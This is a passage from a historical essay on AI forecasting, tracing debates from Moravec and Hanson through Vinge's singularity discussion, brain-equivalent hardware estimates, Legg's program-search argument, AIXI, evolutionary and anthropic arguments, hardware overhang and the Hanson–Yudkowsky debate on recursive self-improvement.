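Hanson, by then at Berkeley, wrote the most searching published comment on Moravec's paper. He said the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would come. He then asked whose computers set the pace of AI progress. If the typical researcher's computer did, he argued, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher did, Moravec had to show that this machine had also been stuck at 1 MIPS until 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of small processors.

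Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy had taught generations of students that they did not need one. He later recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In 1992 Moravec had tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine, but its 4,096 processors lost so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, roughly twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation.

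Hanson's other objection was that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought these fields needed too much computing power. They had gone into fields where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect ability in those fields to improve as computers got faster.

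Moravec thought McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture intelligence by imitating only conscious thought. Most intuition was unconscious, he wrote, and required trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". By including knowledge, Moravec conceded much of Hanson's point. Hanson asked whether he would accept that AI might not gather that knowledge as fast as hardware improved.

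Moravec never quite answered this. He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given 100 trillion operations per second, but maintained that in current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He also said that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would provide it. He was now forecasting that cheap computing would create an industry that would collect the necessary knowledge. This might well happen, but it requires more steps than computing power leading directly to intelligence.

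Other commentators made the same point. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computer scientist in Poland, recalled that the Fifth Generation project, an earlier attempt to build AI, had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, and that little had come of it. Moravec replied that he saw research robots in his own laboratory improve as their processors did. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, and now they drove across country. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that an engineer could match Deep Blue's power by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

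### Ten researchers with supercomputers

At first Moravec treated the proposal to fire most researchers as a political problem. Giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI laboratories would multiply each one's computing power by a hundred, the same gain as waiting about seven years. But he thought the outcry would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money, spent on a hundredth of the researchers, would still give each remaining researcher ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic progress would still speed up. He asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan.

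On 28 March 1998 Moravec replied with a small model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation delivers 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI needs a million times more, or 100 million MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, so a standard workstation becomes powerful enough after about twenty doublings, in year 20. Moravec then kept the computing budget at $100 million a year and divided it among fewer people. Each doubling of a researcher's share brings the date forward by one year. The first three columns below are his, and the last follows from them.

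| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware sufficient in year | Researcher-years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 140 |

The dates hold only if the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time. The last column shows how hard this would be. If the discoveries take 20,000 researcher-years under the first plan, each of the ten researchers would have to be about 143 times as productive, with machines 100 times as powerful. Moravec did not believe they could do enough trial and error.

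Concentrating the computers also doesn't increase the total amount of computing bought by any given date, because all four plans spend the same sum on machines each year. By year 14 that total is only about one sixty-fourth of what it would be by year 20. If discoveries depend on the total number of experiments, the ten researchers have no advantage. Their supercomputers let them run a finished program sooner, but they may not have found one by then.

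Moravec explained his doubts by saying that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". If each researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stumbling on a necessary idea, a thousand researchers have about a 63 percent chance of finding it within a year, while ten researchers have only about a 13 percent chance in fourteen years.

This fits the idea of AI as perspiration, which Moravec supported with an argument from evolution. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures, and he thought engineers had already covered much of the same ground. But the comparison to lottery tickets also weakens his claim about hardware. If progress depends on how many people try, cheap computers alone will not set the pace unless they can do some of the trying themselves.

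Hanson said the model was a start but left out the most important part. It needed to say how many trials were necessary, what each one cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. Better still would be what economists call a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. Here it would give the rate of successful trials from the power of the machines and the number of researchers. A simple version is:

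rate of success = k × Mᵃ × Nᵇ

*M* is the power of each researcher's machine, *N* is the number of researchers, and *k* is a constant. The exponents *a* and *b* set how much each input matters. Replacing 1,000 researchers with ten multiplies *M* by 100 and divides *N* by 100. If *a* and *b* are equal, the rate of success stays the same. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3, the rate rises about sixfold, and if the two are reversed it falls to about a sixth. Moravec's intuition that computing power sets the pace implies a larger *a*, while his remark about lottery tickets implies a larger *b*. Neither man had data to settle the question, and economists were still arguing about such formulas for AI research in 2024 and 2025.

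Hanson added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. This plan is absurd because researchers learn from earlier results, and a million beginners can't do twenty years of successive experiments at once. To the extent that AI needs such a sequence, the software will be either well advanced or far behind when cheap hardware arrives, depending on what people did in the meantime.

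### The debate over Vinge's singularity

Later in 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of a technological singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them, as Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open debate followed on the Extropians email list in September and lasted two weeks.

Bostrom made one of the plainest statements of the hardware argument in his contribution to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). His intuition was that, given adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. He added that nobody could be sure of this. Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, imagined that researchers could already model a small insect's intelligence. If computers became a million times faster over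 the next forty years, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects", unless somebody also found better ways to design minds.

Vinge proposed a way progress could stall even if hardware kept improving. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the steady doubling of computing power. He suggested that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, which means that each tenfold increase in power raises that limit by the same fixed amount.

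Suppose a computer that performs a million operations per second can support software with an effectiveness of 6. A computer a million times faster, at a trillion operations per second, supports an effectiveness of 12, only twice as much. To double effectiveness again, to 24, the hardware must become another trillion times faster. If computing power doubles every year, the first doubling of effectiveness takes about 20 years, the second about 40 and the third about 80. The software improves by the same small amount each year, even though computing power keeps doubling.

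Vinge took this possibility seriously but did not assert that it was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. He had imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had never arrived, after decades in which large software projects kept failing because they were too complex. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden takeoff from large networks of small processors.

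He also suggested how to tell whether superhuman AI was coming. If people still built large systems by conventional engineering, with every step predictable, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful machines began to get their abilities from less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought superhuman AI was probably on its way. Training a neural network is much closer to these less predictable methods than to conventional engineering.

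Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later described something like Vinge's logarithm. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*, he wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he also claimed that the economic and social value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If he is right about the value, AI could still change the world enormously even if its intelligence grows only logarithmically with resources.

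In his own comment on Vinge, Hanson repeated his 1996 warning that each improvement in intelligence might be harder than the last. As evidence, he pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. Max More, a philosopher who also commented, asked why human-level AI should make incredible progress on intelligence when human-level scientists had not. He thought even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments and for slower people and institutions. These points are stronger objections to a transformation within weeks than to one that takes decades, and More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

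On the email list, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AI progress consists of. Yudkowsky saw a few big successes among many failures. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, somebody could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly untrue, he inferred that AI needed a great many small insights that took years to absorb. He noted that Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko and went on to build CYC, a huge collection of everyday knowledge entered by hand. Although Hanson was the sceptic, this put him closer to the perspiration view. He thought progress came from accumulated effort, so he expected it to be gradual.

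Hanson also questioned what would drive Yudkowsky's doubling series. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and that no one would expect doubling the number of chip researchers next year to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that the series only illustrated feedback, and that it left out better thinking, nanotechnology and quantum computing. His confidence now came from his belief that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He was relying on his own ideas about software, not arguing that cheap computing makes such ideas unnecessary.

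In his comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky had also said that humanity could not avoid the singularity except by destroying itself, and that the singularity would be a good thing. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree ("Yes, yes! I want to say"). But he noted that the belief that something is both good and inevitable had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. People who want an outcome and think it inevitable have little reason to look hard for ways it might fail or to ask whether they should stop it. Vinge added that such a belief is sometimes correct, and that the only remedy was to keep comparing the predictions with what happened.

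## 2005 to 2012: hardware passes the lowest estimate and the argument is restated as search

The first of these predictions to be tested was about hardware. By 30 October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than twice Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain. Bostrom noted this in a postscript to his paper and added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years.

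The high and low estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain were meanwhile moving further apart. Scaling up from the early stages of hearing, which scientists understood quite well, gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain, in line with Moravec's estimate from the retina. But in May 2005 IBM and a Swiss institute had started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to copy a column of 10,000 nerve cells from the cortex in fine detail, using a computer that performed 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain in similar detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹, a hundred times his own high estimate. (Using his earlier count of 10¹¹ nerve cells makes the result ten times larger.) He thought that if the project succeeded, it would provide hard evidence of an upper bound, though the real requirement could still be far lower.

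In March 2008 Bostrom added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. He explained that he had outlined "the case for" expecting it by then and had never meant to deny that someone could make a case against it.

### What the crossing refuted

The episode is evidence against the simplest threshold view, that AI appears as soon as any machine matches the brain's computing power, only if Moravec's estimate was right. Blue Gene/L was also a single expensive machine, and Bostrom had warned in 1997 that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for similar power. Moravec's forecast was for a $1,000 computer.

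The excuse about cost got weaker as prices fell. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, calculated that by April 2015 the computing power Moravec attributed to the brain cost about $3 an hour. She reasoned that if his estimate was right and software was a minor problem by comparison, robots should already have been transforming the world. She also thought his price of $1,000 was too low. A $1,000 machine working forty hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, whereas a computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about $1 million. By her reckoning, the commercial test should have come about a decade before Moravec's date.

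Grace argued that if people were sure they had passed brain-equivalent hardware without incident, they could rule out the idea that hardware was overwhelmingly important. But they couldn't be sure, because the most detailed estimate she considered put the price of such hardware at a trillion dollars an hour.

Testing the hardware argument on a fast computer also requires a program to run. The closest anyone had come to copying a brain was a set of simulations described in Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). A team at IBM had simulated 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, roughly the scale of a mouse's cortex, at one-seventh of real speed. The team reported waves of activity like those in a living mouse brain and hoped to extract useful algorithms once the model started to do more interesting things.

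These replies are fair, but they make the threshold view very hard to refute. Somebody who gave up 10¹⁴ in 2005 could switch to the Blue Brain figure and wait for about 16 more doublings, or roughly 16 to 24 years at the pace Bostrom had assumed. Legg's estimate was 10¹⁶, based on 10¹⁴ synapses that each carry about 100 signals per second. He noted that scientists who study the brain's molecules tend to think the requirement is much higher, and that if 10¹⁶ was a hundred times too low, sufficient hardware would take ten more years to arrive. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) gave 10¹⁶ as the speed of Japan's K computer, by then the world's fastest. The largest machines had therefore reached a second estimate, and again no general AI had followed.

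### Why should equal hardware produce AI?

Stuart Armstrong had been going through a large collection of AI forecasts when he wrote *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*. He chose "Moore's Law hence AI!" as the weakest argument in favour, objecting that forecasters very rarely tried to show why a computer with a brain's speed or memory would suddenly give rise to an AI. He quoted Vinge, who had based a forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on the hardware trend, and a forecaster named Eder, who in 1994 expected computers to be as powerful as brains in about forty years.

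Armstrong gave Moravec a little more credit for making his 1977 forecast conditional on software keeping pace with hardware. But Armstrong asked what scale could measure both. He joked about placing the game StarCraft II and the spreadsheet Excel 2003 on a scale of old computers to see which matched an Atari. He argued that anyone who realised software was important should try to model its progress.

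Armstrong was a little unfair to Moravec and Vinge. The sentence he quoted from Moravec did give a reason, that big computers are great aids to programming, and Moravec later described vision programs that needed less handcrafting as machines improved. Vinge had argued that finding the software would take many false starts. But neither had turned his reason into a rate, so nobody could say how much closer a tenfold gain in hardware had brought the software. Armstrong's demand for a model was therefore reasonable.

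One reply to his post asked readers to imagine hardware stuck at the level of the 1970s. Even the most efficient method people could find for human-level AI would then probably need too much computing power for them to experiment with, let alone use. This is a good argument that better hardware is necessary, but the commenter acknowledged that it doesn't show hardware is enough.

### Legg's two effects

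Another reply quoted Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. His version of the argument does connect hardware to software. He gave two reasons why more computing power makes AI easier to design. Researchers can "search larger spaces of programs looking for good algorithms". The program they want can also be less efficient, so more of the programs in any space will be good enough.

Suppose a project is searching for a program that can do some task. Its computer can test a million programs, giving each one unit of computing power, and one program in a billion can do the task within that limit. The project should expect to find 0.001 working programs, so it will almost certainly fail. With a computer a hundred times as powerful, it could test a hundred times as many programs, give each one a hundred times as much power, or do some of both.

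How much a higher limit helps depends on how many more programs qualify. The table shows how many working programs the project should expect in two cases, one where each tenfold rise in the limit multiplies the number of qualifying programs by 20 and one where it multiplies the number by only 5.

| Use of the new computer | 20 times as many qualify | 5 times as many qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tests, 1 unit each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
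| 10 million tests, 10 units each | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 million tests, 100 units each | 0.4 | 0.025 |

The project can always get a hundredfold gain by running more tests. But it can't use the same computing power both to run more tests and to run less efficient programs, so Legg's two effects don't simply multiply. Allowing less efficient programs is worthwhile only if the number that qualify grows faster than the computing power each one uses.

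A commenter called this a "double whammy" and added that a search can also find better ways to search. This third effect is a small feedback loop, and it could matter more than the other two. Someone else thought the whole argument was trivially true and asked what it showed beyond AI being closer today than yesterday. One reply was "It gives us... not much". That seems too harsh, because Legg explained how computing power could substitute for insight, which most of Armstrong's forecasters hadn't done. But he did not say how rare the working programs are, and if only one in 10³⁰ works, a hundredfold gain makes no practical difference.

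Legg nevertheless expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036, according to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post about his forecast. He also expected machines performing 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020. His forecast for human-level AI has changed very little since. In a much later interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave a 50 percent chance that an artificial agent would be able to do the mental tasks most people typically do by 2028.

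### AIXI and the price of blind search

In one sense, unlimited computing power could replace insight, because there would be hardly any software left to invent. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Legg's thesis, described an ideal agent named AIXI, based on Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have generated its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses them all to work out which action will bring the most reward. Hutter proved that such an agent learns to behave optimally in every setting where a general agent can.

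The problem is that the argument assumes "unlimited" computing power. A program is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1, so every additional bit doubles the number of possible programs. A computer a million times as powerful can therefore search programs only 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of text. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, or roughly a dozen characters. Even if the K computer could check each one in a single operation, it would need four million years to check them all.

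One of Armstrong's commenters pointed to AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Such a search needs a fixed amount of computation, so steadily improving hardware must eventually be able to run it. Another commenter answered that the visible universe probably did not contain enough computing power for a reasonable version of AIXI.

The first commenter was right that each doubling of computing power lets the search cover programs one bit longer, but that is a very small gain. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its whole history. There are more possible 400-bit programs than that, and 400 bits is only about fifty characters. An AI program that short would be very surprising, so better hardware will not make a search without hints succeed.

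Practical approximations of AIXI search only some of the possibilities. One of them learned to play Pac-Man by using a narrow family of predictors and sampling possible futures instead of working through them all. Its designers had to choose that family, which limited what the program could learn. Legg wrote in 2008 that none of the scaled-down methods came close to the power of the theory. He had also proved that no simple program can learn to predict every sequence below even a moderate level of complexity. A predictor that general must itself be complex, so it is among the longer programs that blind search can't reach.

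None of this applies to a search that gets useful signals along the way, like the lock whose dials click. Legg stressed this in discussing artificial evolution, which keeps the programs that score best. If the score improves smoothly as programs get closer to the goal, even very large searches can become fairly easy, but a misleading score can make a seemingly simple problem practically unsolvable. So the benefit of better hardware depends heavily on whether somebody has found a good way to score the programs.

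### Rerunning evolution

Natural evolution is the only search known to have produced human intelligence, and it worked without foresight. Moravec and Chalmers had both taken this as a reason to expect engineers to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design, since evolution produced it without foresight. The second is closer to the hardware argument, because it relies on running evolution again on a fast enough computer.

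To estimate how fast a computer would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom counted the nerve cells it would have to imitate. They skipped everything before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because an engineer with electricity doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of living cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Early humans add little to the total, since there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

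The simplest common model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. Very detailed models take about ten billion, and models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one per neuron. Squeezing a billion years into a single year of running time multiplies everything by another billion:

Low: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 operation per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁴

High: 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴

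Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, but the low end seems to be a slip, since their own inputs give 10³⁴. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, a machine like the K computer would need about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Intelligence has disadvantages too, since a bigger brain uses more energy and an animal in a dangerous environment may die before it benefits from learning. A designer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Legg had proposed something similar, starting with trivial pattern-recognition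 problems.

Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much these improvements would save. They thought it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 25 would reduce even the high figure to 10¹⁹, which hardware would reach in about twenty years, but saving only 5 would reduce it to 10³⁹, which would take more than 150 years. They doubted that the savings would be large enough.

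The computing required could also be higher than Shulman and Bostrom calculated, because they left out the bodies and surroundings of the simulated animals. A sceptic might say that general intelligence evolves only in a world as rich as the real one, though Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial world designed for the purpose would probably work better. Using real robots would avoid simulating a world, but important stages of evolution might then take millions of years to repeat.

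The calculation shows that the hardware argument also depends on insight, because simply repeating evolution would take far too much computing power and people would need insight to find shortcuts. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, used the computing power needed to rerun evolution as an upper limit on what AI might need. But even that limit holds only if one rerun of evolution on Earth would be enough.

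### Observers only see the successes

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. If Earth was that lucky, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and the computing power needed would be vastly greater than 10⁴⁴.

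Whether our existence is evidence about the odds depends on an unsettled dispute in probability. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all existing observers. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

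Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because many more observers like us would then exist. It favours this view so strongly that evidence against it of a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. Many people will find it suspicious to learn so much about biology from so little. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for either view, because every evolved observer will find that evolution produced intelligence, whether that is easy or hard.

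Selection guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, so intelligence in other lineages is still evidence of how easily it evolves. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Moravec used such cases in 1976, and they survive this objection fairly well. They show that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal did not take extraordinary luck. Nervous systems themselves might have, since according to Shulman and Bostrom they evolved only once. There may also have been a hard step between clever animals and people.

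The timing of evolution gives another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. When a planet happens to complete several hard steps anyway, they tend to be spread at random over that period. The chance that all *n* of them fall within the first fraction *f* of the time is then:

fⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so people appeared after about 80 percent of the time available. With seven hard steps, the chance of completing them all this early is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, as Hanson had calculated in 1998. With a hundred steps, it would be about two in ten billion.

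So there were probably only a few hard steps, and very likely no more than one in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, and one sufficiently improbable step would make intelligence extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution without destroying it. I think that's right for the claim that AI can be engineered, but the argument gives hardly any support to a prediction of when.

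### Hardware overhang

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) added a time limit to the hardware argument, saying that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of inexpensive brain-equivalent computing. They then asked what would happen if the software took much longer while hardware kept improving.

They had some reason to expect a delay. Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his account of their conference talk, that better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but that in many fields the link was weak. Better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

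Sandberg's explanation was that AI depends on steps that people must take in order. An experimenter has to wait for one result before planning the next test, and 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 working for ten. This is the opposite of Moravec's remark about lottery tickets, which people can buy in any number on the same day.

Suppose that human-level AI needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first such AI will appear about when the largest affordable computer reaches that speed. Its owners can run only one copy until they get better or additional machines. If the software instead arrives fifteen years later, and computing power doubles every eighteen months, the same budget will pay for about a thousand copies on the first day. If it arrives thirty years later, the budget will pay for about a million. The computing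 power beyond what the AI needs is called the *hardware overhang*.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI early, with growth at first no faster than that of hardware, while pessimists about software should expect it late and then very suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. A sudden transition would be more dangerous, because societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and whoever built it first would gain a large advantage.

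The argument works best if the first successful program is efficient, but Legg's second effect suggests it might not be. Cheap hardware lets researchers accept wasteful programs, so the first one that works may use nearly all the computing power they have, even if it arrives decades late. Engineers could then create an overhang by improving the program. If they made it a hundred times more efficient, the same hardware could run a hundred copies.

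The early case isn't necessarily gentle either. Vinge had expected that finding the right program would take more computing power than running it. If he was right, the machines used for the search could run many copies of the program as soon as researchers found it, and there would be an overhang from the start.

The late case has a further difficulty. Shulman and Sandberg got their overhang by assuming that AI research moves slowly because its steps must come in order and extra researchers don't help much. But if ten times as many human researchers can't do ten years' work in one, a thousand copies of a human-level AI may have the same problem. They could still do a thousand people's ordinary jobs, which would be an enormous change. To speed up research by a similar factor, they would have to think faster or be better at research, and they would still have to wait for their experiments.

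Sandberg found it hard to say what anyone should do about a late breakthrough. Governments could prepare institutions for it, but they have little reason to maintain elaborate protections against something that looks unlikely. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law but questioned who would want to. Working harder on software now would bring AI sooner, when there would be less spare hardware, but he presumed that someone would already have removed the obstacles if that were easy. He also suggested speeding up work on copying human brains into computers, which seemed more likely to be limited by hardware. But if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, this would also produce a hardware overhang.

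## 2008 to 2014: whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

A hardware overhang could let people run thousands of copies of the first human-level AI, but how much those copies would improve AI depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had disagreed about this since 1996, argued about it again in a long series of blog posts in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself enormously. Yudkowsky now called Moore's law a red herring, so his case depended on the self-improvement loop alone.

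### Tools that improve tools

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It would use each new version of its tools to build the next, and keep the best ones to itself until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this kind of self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text now used on the web. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had never made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software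 would have helped them much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's loop was too weak, but he attributed this to the tools leaving the engineers' own minds unchanged. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the website LessWrong, applies Amdahl's law to such tools. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the day looking through code, making that step instant saves only 5 percent of the day.

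Yudkowsky thought that nearly all past progress had left the process behind it mostly unchanged. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. A few inventions, such as sexual reproduction, did change it, and each began a new era. People have likewise built up science and technology with roughly the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its whole design would be improving the thing that makes the improvements, so he expected past growth rates to be a poor guide to what it would do.

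Hanson replied that this theory was new and untested, and that it seemed to get history wrong. If changes in how minds work matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three increases look similar in size. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson attributed farming to gradually accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists that a smaller economy could not have supported.

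Hanson had the better historical evidence, but no system that could redesign its own mind had ever existed, so history could not test Yudkowsky's main claim. Hanson also expected rapid growth, having predicted that the world economy might double every month to every year once machines could do people's work. His argument about small insights is mainly a reason to doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind. Even if progress needs a large community, a million copies of an AI might form one.

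### Interest on thought

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used savings to explain what kind of loop he meant. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent reinvests four-fifths of the interest each year, the holdings grow 4 percent a year and reach about $711,000 after fifty years.

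Yudkowsky tested whether a self-improvement loop was strong by imagining a sudden improvement from outside and asking how much it would speed up growth. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, they might double the power of their chips in 17 months instead of 18. But if the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, hardware that had doubled in power six times would make them work 64 times as fast.

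This is the doubling series of 1996 again, now as an equation. Let *y* be the total time the researchers have experienced. If their computers' speed grows exponentially with *y*, then:

dy/dt = eʸ

The solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky said none of this would really happen, and it left out the most interesting possibility, smarter researchers. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on computers from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together, but admitted he didn't know how much computing the work took.

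Hanson pointed out that a loop in which each step encourages the next need not accelerate, and that the model omitted things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop could stall. But earlier that month he had argued, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process turned on itself should either flatline or "FOOM", and would almost certainly not resemble human-scale progress. That claim is too strong, because growth is steady in the borderline case of the 1996 series, where the work doubles each time, and it could be as slow as human progress.

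Yudkowsky was more careful in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the question as an open problem about returns on investment, where the investment is thought and the return is a mind that thinks better. He began with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes.

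The chain reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k* of 1.0006, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Even with an exact value of *k*, you can't calculate how fast a chain reaction grows unless you also know how long each round takes.

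Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI:

- With *k* below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that *w* units of thought improve a system by log *w* units. A thousand units then bring a gain of 3, and reinvesting it raises the gain only to log 1,003, or 3.0013.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, because even a very good system contributes only a small part of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
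- With *k* well above 1 and little delay, an AI rewrites its software or acquires more computers, and improves a great deal before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

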